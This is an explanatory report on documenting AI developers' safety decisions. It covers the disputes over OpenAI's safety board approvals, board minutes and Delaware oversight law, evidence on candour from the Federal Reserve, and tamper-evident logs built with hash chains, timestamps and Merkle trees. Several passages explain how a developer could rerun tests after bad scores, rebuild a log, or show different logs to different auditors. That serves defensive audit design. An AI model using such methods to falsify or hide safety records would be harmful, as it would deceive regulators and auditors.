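Several disputes at OpenAI concern whether a review board had approved something. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before their first release. Microsoft says the board's processes date to 2021 and that the board reviewed GPT-4, but these statements do not establish what happened before that review.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, wrote in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that OpenAI's safety board had not yet approved the model. They also said Microsoft first denied the test, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, instead links Microsoft's confirmation to a later investigation by *The New Yorker*. NeuronFeed reports that Rosie Campbell,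 a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in court in 2026 that the test took place before the board had evaluated GPT-4.

Accounts of who knew about the test at the time rest mostly on recollection. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against it, yet OpenAI's leadership did not hear of it at the time. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. A dated entry for each use of GPT-4 outside OpenAI, naming who authorised it and who was informed, would have settled most of these questions.

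A separate dispute concerns features of GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, says that Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* adds, from a summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, that Toner had asked for the documentation. If so, she was able to correct what the directors had heard because there were written records, although the public accounts of these events are second-hand. A separate entry for each feature, with its decision and date, would be more useful than a single entry for "GPT-4 enhancements", which could have supported either version.

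At the 2026 trial of Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, the court heard a recorded deposition from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to AI Directory, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal team had exempted a new model from the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's, and she made sure the model went through the board anyway.

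McCauley gave a similar account in her deposition and, according to Sarkari Forms, named the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. If the two witnesses were describing the same episode, that contention conflicts with Murati's testimony. An exemption from the legal team would have been recorded as a waiver with a lawyer's name, a reason and a date, and a completed review would have left a dated decision. With both records, a court could also distinguish a false statement from an honest misunderstanding between Altman and Kwon.

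The witnesses spoke under oath, but they were recalling events from years earlier. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used their testimony to attack Altman's credibility. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no decisive document had emerged after two weeks of testimony, and the judge remarked that the trial came down to whom the jurors believed. Both comments were about the whole case, which mainly concerned OpenAI's founding purpose, but they also apply well to the dispute over safety approvals.

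### Internal audit

Toner was a director who happened to ask for documentation. Gomez and colleagues propose a permanent internal audit team that would make such checks routinely and report directly to the board, not to the executives whose decisions it examines. Large listed companies and banks already have such teams. The board approves an audit plan based on the company's main risks, and the auditors test whether the controls against those risks work.

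Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance. They judge model audits to be the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. They rate governance audits as cheaper and valid for longer, since approval rules change less often. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements from audits at AI companies.

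For the invented release, an auditor could confirm that the executive had the authority to accept the risk, that someone answered the safety lead, that the filter was running on 31 March, and that the evaluation team repeated the test by 19 April. Most of these checks require no expertise in machine learning, but their timing matters. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover roughly three releases, all of which would already have happened. They therefore also consider quarterly, ad hoc and continuous audits, which would burden the audited teams more.

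Auditors' independence is also a difficulty, especially in companies where the founders still dominate. In-house auditors can see sensitive material with less risk of leaks, but outsiders may doubt their independence. One compromise is for an internal head of audit to bring in outside specialists for particular reviews.

### Reasons written after the choice

One view is that decision records mostly lead people to write better excuses for choices they have already made. An executive who has already promised a launch date, for example, can still write a flawless record that lists the options, answers objections and cites the evidence, even though none of it affected his decision.

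The usual reply is that people must record their reasons before they know the outcome. In the invented case, that could mean the outcome of the release or of the test. The executive wrote his reasons on 20 March, before anyone could know whether the release would cause harm. If it did, he could not later claim to have relied on evidence he had never seen. But both test scores were already available, so he could have chosen his reasons to suit the answer he wanted.

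Only the test plan of 6 March was written before any scores were known. It specified one run with the original prompts, so under that plan the 62% counts. The team may be right that those prompts gave away answers, but it offered this explanation only after a result over the limit. A better plan would have included a rule for faulty prompts, such as having reviewers who had not seen the scores decide whether to rerun the test.

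Following a plan strictly can mean relying on tests that turn out to be flawed or too easy. OpenAI faced this problem with Astra when it retired two of its three tests for the most dangerous level of biological capability and added three new ones. It published the retired tests' results one last time alongside the new results, so readers can check whether the change altered the conclusion. The hypothetical developer could likewise report both scores.

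Even so, dates show only the order in which people wrote documents, which may differ from the order in which they made decisions. A vague reason can also fit any outcome, as OpenAI's unspecified limit on monitoring could. The reply works best when the record contains something that could prove wrong, such as a figure, a deadline or a prediction. A rationalisation then has some value too, because it commits the executive to a claim that others can test, in this case that the filter will stop dangerous questions.

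An auditor can find patterns across a series of records that a single record would not show. If the hypothetical developer repeats tests whenever the prompts look faulty, some repeats should follow suspiciously low scores. An auditor who reads twenty records and finds that every repeat followed a score over the limit has good reason to doubt the developer's explanations, even if each one is convincing on its own.

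## Records of board deliberations

In the invented case, the board heard about the planned release four days after the executive accepted the risk. His decision record shows what he knew, but only a record of the meeting could show whether the directors also knew about the 62% score and whether any of them objected.

### What company minutes contain

Minutes usually list the date, the attendees, the topics, the documents managers presented and the resolutions the board passed. They rarely include who argued for what. A lawyer or company secretary drafts them after the meeting, and the directors approve the draft, often at their next meeting. Remarks that look awkward by then may well be removed.

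Lawyers keep minutes short because an opponent in a lawsuit may get hold of them. If a director wonders aloud whether the company is being reckless, a plaintiff can quote the remark years later without the reassuring answer that followed. Detailed minutes are also more likely to contradict a director's later testimony. But lawyers still want enough detail to prove that the board met, received information and considered it.

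A board can record its deliberations at roughly three levels of detail. Suppose that on 24 March one director argued for delaying the release until the evaluation team had repeated the test.

| Level of record | Contents | What a reader would learn about 24 March |
|---|---|---|
| Resolutions only | Decisions and votes | Nothing about the model, because the board heard a report and did not vote |
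| Structured summary | Evidence the directors saw, main arguments, dissent, follow-up | The directors saw both scores and the safety lead's email; one of them wanted to wait; managers replied that the filter was enough |
| Full transcript or recording | Every word | All of this, plus who pressed the point, who changed their mind and how long the discussion lasted |

The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), keeps records at all three levels, and comparing them shows that formal votes leave out most of the disagreement. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) found that 22% of the recommendations members voiced between 1970 and 2008 differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents. *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) found a wider gap under Alan Greenspan, who chaired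 the committee from 1987 to 2006. Official dissent was 7.5%, while disagreement in discussions of the short-term rate was around 30%.

The person who writes a structured summary may leave out an exchange that later matters. A transcript avoids this problem but is long. A two-hour meeting at 150 words a minute produces 18,000 words.

### The duty to oversee critical risks

Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have given directors a strong reason to record discussions of safety in their minutes. Since the 1996 *Caremark* case, directors of Delaware companies have had to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. If they don't, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf.

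*Marchand v. Barnhill* arose from a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream that killed three people and led to a recall of all the company's products. A lower court dismissed a shareholder's lawsuit, but Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dismissal (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*). According to the law firm Troutman (2019), the complaint alleged that the board had no food-safety committee, no process that required managers to keep it informed and no schedule for discussing food safety. The board's minutes also showed no regular discussion of the subject. Writing for the court, Chief Justice Strine (2019) rejected the argument that nominal compliance with food regulations showed that the board itself was monitoring safety.

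The Boeing case applied the same duty to aircraft. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021, Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to pursue claims that the directors had set up no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and had ignored warning signs after it (The D&O Diary, *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion*, 2021). The shareholders had little direct evidence of what directors said to each other about safety, but this helped their case because the judge inferred that if the documents Boeing handed over contained no evidence clearing the directors, none existed (Weil, *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight*, 2021). The case settled for $237.5 million (JD Supra, *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*).

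Both rulings came early in the litigation, when the judges were deciding whether the allegations could proceed, not whether they were true. Even at that stage, a Boeing director who had asked hard questions about safety would have been much better off if the minutes had recorded them.

A court would probably treat dangerous capabilities as a central risk for a company that does little besides build AI models. This is less certain for Google's parent, Alphabet, which has many other businesses. Directors' legal duty is mainly to pay attention to such risks, and courts seldom second-guess the decisions they then make. A line in the minutes each quarter stating that the board had "reviewed model safety" could therefore help the directors in court, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from it.

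### Which documents shareholders may inspect

Shareholders often prepare such lawsuits by using section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose. After the Boeing ruling, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) reminded directors to document their safety oversight in a form the company could produce when shareholders request records.

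On 25 March 2025, Delaware narrowed this right. The law now limits "books and records", which it previously left undefined, to a list of formal documents. The list includes board minutes and the materials that directors received. Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) notes a three-year limit for some other categories, such as the minutes of shareholder meetings. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the change also covers earlier requests, except those that shareholders made on or before 17 February 2025.

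In the invented case, a shareholder with a proper purpose could therefore ask for the minutes of 24 March and the slides that managers showed the board. The shareholder could not normally get the safety lead's email unless managers had included it in the board's papers.

*Delaware Amends Section 220* (Cooley, 2025) describes two exceptions. If a company has no minutes, a court may order it to produce their "functional equivalent", which might include emails or notes that show what the board did, but only as far as the shareholder's purpose requires. A court may also order the company to hand over other specific records if the shareholder shows a "compelling need" and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. This test is hard to meet because the shareholder has to prove that the records are essential without having read them.

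A company therefore has a better chance of protecting its emails if it keeps formal minutes, even thin ones, than if it keeps none. But if a lawsuit follows, thin minutes leave the directors open to the inference that the judge drew in the Boeing case. A board is safest if it keeps regular minutes that show what it examined, though the law gives it much less reason to record who disagreed.

In November 2025, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* reported that case law since the amendment had confirmed the section 220 inspection right as a viable tool for shareholders. It added that companies with thorough and consistent board records would be able to use the amendment's protections.

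### Safety bodies at three AI developers

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. A board-level Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can halt a release.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions about a model's risk level and safeguards. They share these decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 names several internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that may review the company's response when a model reaches a warning threshold. These councils are separate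 from Alphabet's board of directors.

None of the three companies routinely publishes minutes of these bodies' meetings. System cards and risk reports sometimes give a body's conclusion, but outsiders usually learn of disagreements through leaks or testimony, as they did with OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board. The public can find out which body should have reviewed a model, but rarely learns what its members saw or whether they agreed.

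### Whether recording makes people less candid

The main objection to fuller records is that people speak less freely when they expect others to read their words. Greenspan made this argument to Congress in 1993, when politicians wanted the Federal Reserve to publish detailed accounts of its meetings. He feared that the public record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", because members would stop testing half-formed ideas on each other.

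The committee's 19 members are the seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional banks. All join the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one meeting. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, most members learned that staff had also typed up the discussions and kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish future ones too, with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore test his prediction by comparing what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said when they expected publication.

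In the best-known comparison, *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) coded whether each member spoke against Greenspan's proposed interest rate at meetings from 1989 to 1997. *The Cost of Central Bank Transparency*, their summary of this work, reports that members were less likely to voice disagreement after 1993, even allowing for economic conditions and inflation forecasts. As a check, they ran the same analysis on the votes and found no difference. They expected this because the Federal Reserve had always published votes, so publishing the transcripts should not have affected them.

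Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, used Meade's data to compare 32 meetings from 1989–1992 with 32 from 1994–1997. Among voting members, spoken dissents fell from 48 of 325 opinions (15%) to 27 of 320 (8%). But dissenting votes also fell, from 35 to 13, although the new transparency policy gave members no new reason to hide them, so something else may have made the committee more harmonious. Gardner and Woolley, in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, examined transcripts from 1978 to 2007 and attributed the changes to leadership, not transparency.

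In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tried to separate the effect of transparency from everything else that changed in those years. They reasoned that newcomers have more to prove than veterans, whose abilities outsiders already know, so publication should affect newcomers more. They followed the 19 people who were members in October 1993 through the four years before and after. By comparing newcomers with veterans at the same meetings, they could rule out causes that affected everyone equally, such as a recession.

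The study also analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members present a prepared reading of the economy. In the policy discussion, they respond to the chair's proposal and have less opportunity to prepare.

| Change after October 1993 | Economic discussion: average member | Economic discussion: extra change for newcomers | Policy discussion: average member | Policy discussion: extra change for newcomers |
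|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | No clear change | No clear change | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | No clear change | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |

All percentages are relative to the average before the change. The columns for newcomers show how much more their behaviour changed than that of colleagues with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve.

The results support both sides. In the economic discussion, newcomers came better prepared, citing more figures and covering a wider range of topics. In the policy discussion, they spoke up less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Hansen and his co-authors then measured influence by checking whether the topics a member raised predicted what others talked about later. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including on Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that the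 gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. This is encouraging, but a member can influence what others discuss without improving the decision.

Iaryczower and colleagues looked more directly at the quality of members' recommendations. They analysed 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings using a mathematical model of how members weigh good policy against their reputations. Transparency reduced disagreement, but it also made correct recommendations more likely overall, because members held back their personal biases to look competent. Recommendations improved in recessions but got worse in booms. These estimates depend heavily on the model, since nobody can directly observe which interest rate was correct. By contrast, in a laboratory experiment comparing three levels of transparency, *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes found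 that committees pooled their members' information less well when outsiders could see more.

### From a central bank to a company board

The evidence from the Federal Reserve concerns published records, while most proposals for AI developers would give board records only to auditors or regulators. A smaller audience should have a smaller effect on candour. But shareholders can sue directors personally, a threat that central bankers don't face over interest rates. Directors who know about the Boeing settlement may therefore be more guarded than the members of Greenspan's committee were.

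The gain from preparation is also hard to transfer to AI companies. Committee members consider the same question about eight times a year and have their own economists to help them. Directors of an AI company may see a dangerous-capability result only occasionally, and they depend on managers for the details. Directors who know the record will list their questions might read the test report more carefully, but they can't easily gather evidence to challenge it.

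Conformity may be the more serious risk for a company board. At the Federal Reserve, the members who went quiet in the policy discussion were disproportionately newcomers. On an AI company's board, the newcomer may be a safety specialist whose doubts the other directors most need to hear. The chief executive is often also a director, and may dominate the board much as Greenspan dominated his committee.

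Discussion can also move outside the recorded meeting. Greenspan warned that publication would lead members to settle matters one-on-one before the official meeting. Swank and his co-authors cite Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, who described a livelier exchange among the governors, without the regional presidents, on the day before the committee met. Meyer joined after the change, so his account can't show how much of this was new. The committee also broadly follows a federal open-meetings law that discourages the full membership from meeting informally in advance. Company directors have no such rule and can talk by phone or in messages that delete themselves. If they did, even a perfect transcript of the 24 March meeting would record only the formal part of the decision.

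### Ways to protect candour

Delayed publication is the most obvious remedy, but the Federal Reserve's transcripts already had a five-year delay, which is shorter than most careers, and members' behaviour still changed. The European Central Bank chose a 30-year delay for minutes from before 2015, which would reassure almost anyone. But a record of the invented release that stayed closed until 2056 would be useful mainly to historians. Delay works better for the public than for an auditor, who needs to see the record while the company can still act on it.

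Under sealed storage, an outside custodian would hold the full transcript and open it only after a defined event, such as a serious accident or a court order. Most transcripts would never be opened, so directors would have less to fear from a clumsy remark. But they would have to trust the seal, and the events of 1993 give them reason to doubt it. Committee members had believed that the tapes no longer existed. They learned otherwise that year, and within weeks political pressure led to a decision to publish. A private contract with a custodian also might not stop a court from demanding the transcript.

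The third remedy is to record dissent without attributing it. From 1936, the Federal Reserve published short accounts of its meetings that did not name the speakers, including throughout the time when members believed their words were private. The minutes of 24 March could similarly record that one director wanted to wait for the repeat test, along with the reason and the managers' answer. Outsiders might still guess the name if the board is small or only one director has a background in safety. Some dissenters will also want their names in the minutes to protect themselves in a later lawsuit.

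Meade and Stasavage detected no effect of the transcripts on formal votes, which the Federal Reserve published by name both before and after 1993. A board could therefore attribute votes while leaving the arguments anonymous, but it would have to hold a vote. In the invented case, the board only heard a report, so a director who disagreed with the release had no formal opportunity to oppose it.

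## Making alteration detectable

Board minutes, test results and risk acceptances are files that someone at the company can usually edit. In the invented case, an executive could change the first score from 62% to 59% in June, or delete a director's doubts from the minutes of 24 March. Software can't reliably stop a person who controls the computer from doing this, but it can make the change visible to anyone who checks.

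### Hash chains

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. The hash of each entry covers the entry's own text and the hash of the entry before it:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(entry<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>i−1</sub>)

H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into 32 bytes. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value, which is the word "GENESIS" in Ojewale and colleagues' library.

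The table applies the formula to three entries from the invented case. The hashes are made up and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Stored hash | Correct hash after someone changes 62% to 59% |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 9 March: first test, 62% | a41c | 5e07 |
| 2. 16 March: second test, 57% | 93d8 | c2b6 |
| 3. 20 March: executive accepts the risk | 1f6a | 80e3 |

If the executive edits only the score, a checking program computes 5e07 for the first entry, finds a41c in the file and reports a mismatch. If he also replaces a41c with 5e07, the first entry passes but the second fails, because the software originally computed 93d8 from a41c. To hide the edit, he has to replace all three hashes.

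Someone who controls the whole log file can edit an entry and easily rebuild the chain of hashes. The hash function is public and needs no secret key, so they can run it again on every entry from the edited one onwards. Even with a million entries, this would take an ordinary computer only seconds and would produce a valid chain for a false history. They could also delete the last entry of a three-entry log, and the remaining two would still verify.

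Replaying a hash chain can confirm that a log is intact only if the auditor has the latest hash from a source outside the log. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has "altered or truncated" the trail, but their checking program reads only the log file. It would catch a deletion from the beginning or middle, because the next entry would no longer match, but it would miss a cut at the end or a completely rebuilt chain. Ojewale and colleagues mention outside timestamping services as an optional way to strengthen the log, but these should be required for safety-critical decisions.

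### Lodging the latest hash with outsiders

The developer can fix this by sending the latest hash to someone it does not control, such as a regulator or an outside auditor. Suppose it sends 1f6a to an auditor on 20 March. When the auditor recomputes the chain in June, an edited log will end in 80e3 and a log without its third entry will end in 93d8, so neither will match the hash sent in March. The recipient has to store only 32 bytes.

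Because each hash depends on all the entries before it, one lodged hash protects the whole log up to that point. Newer entries can still be changed without detection until the developer lodges the next hash. If the developer lodged one only at the release on 31 March, the evaluation team would have 22 days to change the first score. Hourly hashes would take up about 280 kilobytes a year, so the developer has little reason to lodge them less often.

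Stornetta and his co-authors (1992) set out the general principle for proving when a document was created. To prove that it existed before a given moment, its owner has to cause an event, based on the document, that others can observe. To prove that it was created after a given moment, the document has to include something nobody could have predicted earlier, such as that day's closing share prices. Audit trails mostly need the first kind of proof, because the usual suspicion is that someone backdated a record.

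### Signatures and timestamps

The developer might deny having sent a lodged hash. A digital signature settles this dispute. The developer uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key.

A signature does not prove when someone signed. The safety lead could sign an objection in June and type "18 March" at the top. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) seeks a digital equivalent of the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. The paper starts with a service that stores a dated copy of every document, but this service would see its customers' secrets and might lose or misdate the copies. In the improved version, the customer sends only a hash. The service adds the date and time, signs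 the result and returns it as a certificate, so it doesn't need to keep anything.

A dishonest service could still sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta therefore proposed that each certificate include details of the previous one, which usually belongs to a different customer. If the developer bribed the service in June to date an objection 18 March, the next certificate from 18 March should contain a trace of that objection, but another customer has held that certificate since March and it contains none. The service and its accomplices could still prepare a false chain longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check. Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* demonstrates a collusion attack on the scheme.

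Their second scheme needs no central service. The document's hash selects a group of people from a public directory, effectively at random, and each of them signs and dates it. A forger has to find a document whose hash selects only accomplices. If a tenth of the people in the directory would help the forger and the hash selects 30, forgery takes about 10<sup>30</sup> attempts, too many even for a company with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. But the scheme needs 30 people who answer promptly every time, and few regulators or auditors would want to do that.

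Both schemes show only that a document existed by a certain date, not when someone wrote it. Haber and Stornetta advise treating a timestamp as evidence that nobody has backdated the document.

### Keys that cannot forge past entries

Lodging a hash every hour still leaves up to an hour's entries exposed. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to protect these entries against an intruder who takes over the logging computer.

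The logging computer and a second, trusted machine start with the same secret key. For each new entry, the logging computer uses its current key to compute an authentication code, a checksum that only someone with that key can produce. It then hashes the key to make the next one, and permanently erases the old one:

key<sub>j+1</sub> = H(key<sub>j</sub>)

Nobody can feasibly reverse a hash, so an intruder who arrives after the twentieth entry finds only the twenty-first key. He can write false entries from then on, but he can't forge the first twenty or replace any he deletes. The trusted machine can derive every key from the first one, so it will discover any gap when the two machines next communicate. A log that ends properly also has a closing entry, which the intruder can't forge at an earlier point.

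Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing deletion requires a physical medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disc or paper. They mention that Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who tracked a hacker through his laboratory's computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

Whether the scheme would reveal an AI developer's changes to its own log depends on who holds the first key. If the developer's own security team runs the trusted machine, the log is protected from hackers and from most of the developer's engineers. But the company's leadership could order the security team to hand over the first key and then rebuild the entire log. To guard against that, an outsider has to hold the first key or receive regular hashes of the log.

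Schneier and Kelsey also suggest having several machines record each other's latest hashes. A developer could link the logs of its training cluster, evaluation servers and approval system. Anyone who wanted to change the 62% figure unnoticed would then need the cooperation of the operators of all three systems.

### Merkle trees

To prove that one entry belongs to a hash chain, the developer has to supply data on every later entry up to the lodged hash. A Merkle tree makes this proof much shorter.

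The timeline of the invented case has eight events, from the end of training on 2 March to the release on 31 March. The software hashes each entry, then hashes neighbouring pairs of results to get four hashes, then two, and finally one. This last hash, the root, depends on every entry, and the developer deposits it with outsiders.

The first biological-weapons test is entry 3. An auditor who has this entry and the root can check that the entry is in the log with three more hashes from the developer:

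| Step | The auditor starts with | The developer supplies | The auditor computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hash of entry 3 | Hash of entry 4 | Hash of entries 3–4 |
| 2 | Hash of entries 3–4 | Hash of entries 1–2 | Hash of entries 1–4 |
| 3 | Hash of entries 1–4 | Hash of entries 5–8 | Root |

If the result equals the lodged root, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the auditor sees it. This is an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 2<sup>20</sup> entries, slightly more than a million, needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The auditor doesn't have to see any other entry.

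A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains an older one unchanged. Suppose a regulator received a root on 16 March, when the log had four entries, and another on 31 March, when it had eight. The developer supplies the combined hash of entries 5–8. The regulator hashes the old root together with it, and the result should match the new root. If someone had changed the 62% figure between those dates, the two would not match. Most pairs of log sizes need more than one hash, but a log of 2<sup>20</sup> entries needs at most 21.

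In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) measured the computing resources needed to run a log of this kind. They collected four million events from 13 servers in their university department over 106 hours, and replayed them 20 times to get a log of 80 million events.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Proof for a random entry with a hash chain | 800 megabytes |
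| Proof for a random entry with their tree | About 3 kilobytes |
| New entries per second on one processor core, signing after each | 1,750 |
| New entries per second if other hardware does the signing | 10,500 |
| Inclusion proofs per second for recent entries, held in memory | 8,600 |
| Inclusion proofs per second for entries from anywhere in the log | 32 |
| Storage | 14.0 gigabytes for the events and 13.6 for the tree |

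Their proofs are longer than 640 bytes partly because each hash came with extra data for searching the log. Writing a million entries at the slower of the two speeds would have taken less than ten minutes on a single core of a 2009 desktop processor, so computing time is a poor excuse for not keeping such a log.

Crosby and Wallach insist that a log is tamper-evident only if someone audits it. If a developer knows that nobody will ever check a particular root, it can freely change the entries that only this root protects. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors could save effort by checking roots at random, which would soon expose anyone who tampered regularly. But a developer might need to alter only one test score, which random checks could miss, so an auditor should check every root from the weeks around a release.

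### Certificate Transparency and its witnesses

Merkle trees already support a large public system of logs called Certificate Transparency. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the site's identity. A hacked or careless authority can issue a certificate to an impostor. In 2011, hackers used the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue a false certificate for Google.

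Certificate authorities now submit their certificates to public logs. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies an experimental second version of this system. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a fixed time. Browsers can refuse certificates without such timestamps, which gives authorities a strong reason to log everything they issue. Website owners, or services acting for them, watch the logs for certificates the owners never requested. Laurie and colleagues stress that the logs themselves neither prevent nor detect bad certificates, and that the system depends on interested people checking the logs.

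An AI developer can copy the logs used for public certificates, but it can't rely on the public to monitor them, because entries such as the results of a biological-weapons test are secret. Only an auditor with access to the entries could notice a suspicious one. The developer could more easily imitate the browser's refusal to accept unlogged certificates by having its release software block any model without an inclusion proof for its risk acceptance. *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a January 2026 draft by Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, goes in a similar direction by building public logging into the certificate itself.

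Certificate Transparency also has a weakness that would carry over to AI: a dishonest operator can show different logs to different readers. The invented developer could keep one log with both test scores for its regulator and another with only the 57% for its insurer. Each log would have its own root and pass every inclusion and consistency proof, so the regulator and the insurer would discover the deception only if they compared roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge the problem and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, because their specification does not cover methods for comparing roots. *CTng* (Kong, 2026) says the system is still vulnerable to this attack.

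Witnesses are the main proposed defence. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a witness as an independent party that receives each new root and signs it only after checking a consistency proof against the roots it signed before. One honest witness is enough to show that a log has only grown. Readers accept a root only if a minimum number of witnesses have signed it, which rules out showing different logs to different readers.

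Suppose there are 15 witnesses and readers require ten signatures. To get two conflicting logs accepted, the developer needs ten signatures on each, or 20 in total. At least five witnesses must then sign both, which an honest witness would never do, so the developer needs at least five dishonest witnesses. If readers required only eight signatures, one dishonest witness would be enough.

Witnesses don't look at the entries, so a university or even a rival developer could serve as one without learning any secrets beyond how fast the log grows. But they can't tell whether an entry is true. The witness network is also young. transparency.dev reports 15 dedicated witness devices with trusted custodians around the world, all of which depend on the reputation of one team, TrustFabric. IPng Networks, which runs several of the 2026 certificate logs, lists its own witnesses as "testing" and "staging"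 on its page *Certificate Transparency*. An AI developer that wanted several independent witnesses today would probably have to recruit some itself.

### Commitments to secret results

A developer may want to keep a test result private but be able to prove later that it had the result on 9 March. On that day, it can publish a commitment, which is a hash that fixes the record's content without revealing it.

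A published hash does not keep a record secret if the content is easy to guess. If the developer publishes the hash of "62%", an outsider can hash all 101 whole-number scores from 0% to 100% in a fraction of a millisecond and see which one matches. Hashing a longer record may not help, because a former employee who knows its format and most of its contents could try each possible score in the same way.

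The solution is to add random padding. The developer generates 32 random bytes, hashes them together with the score, and keeps the bytes secret:

commitment = H(random bytes, "62%")

An outsider would now have to guess the bytes as well, and there are about 10<sup>77</sup> possibilities. To reveal the score, the developer publishes it with the bytes, and anyone can recompute the hash. The developer can't claim the score was 57%, because it would have to find other bytes that give the same hash with the new score, which is infeasible.

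In a Merkle tree, every entry needs its own padding. The inclusion proof for the first test contains the hash of entry 4, which records the second test. Without padding, a reader allowed to see only the first score could work out the second by trial and error.

Padding gives the developer two ways to cheat. It could claim to have lost the padding bytes for an embarrassing entry, so an auditor should treat any entry the developer can't open as a failed check. It could also publish one commitment to a score of 62% and another to 57%, then open only the one it prefers. If both are numbered entries in one log, the auditor can demand to see both. Cryptography doesn't solve the problem of scores that never entered the log.

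### Deleting personal data

Append-only logs seem to conflict with privacy law. In the European Union, people can often require a company to erase their personal data, though not, for example, when another law requires the company to keep it. An audit trail contains the names of testers and managers, and it may contain users' conversations with a model.

The usual solution is to keep personal data in separate files and log only a hash of each file, computed with random padding. When someone has a right to erasure, the developer deletes the file and its padding. The log can still be verified because its hashes have not changed, and without the padding nobody can use the remaining hash to test a guess about what the file contained. Alternatively, the developer encrypts each person's data with a separate key and destroys that key on request, which also makes any forgotten backups unreadable.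 Whether a leftover hash still counts as personal data is a legal question, so it is safest to record as little as possible. For most log entries "tester 14" is enough, with a separate list of names, but the executive who accepted the risk should stay identifiable for as long as the law allows.

Crosby and Wallach developed a way to delete whole entries and prove that the deletion was legitimate. Each entry carries a label such as "must keep", and each hash higher up the tree also covers a record of whether any entry below it has that label. The operator can remove a branch with no "must keep" entries, keep the hash at its top, and show an auditor that nothing in it had to stay. In one trial on the four million events, they took 14 seconds to delete everything except the events from one server, which left 1.92% of the log.

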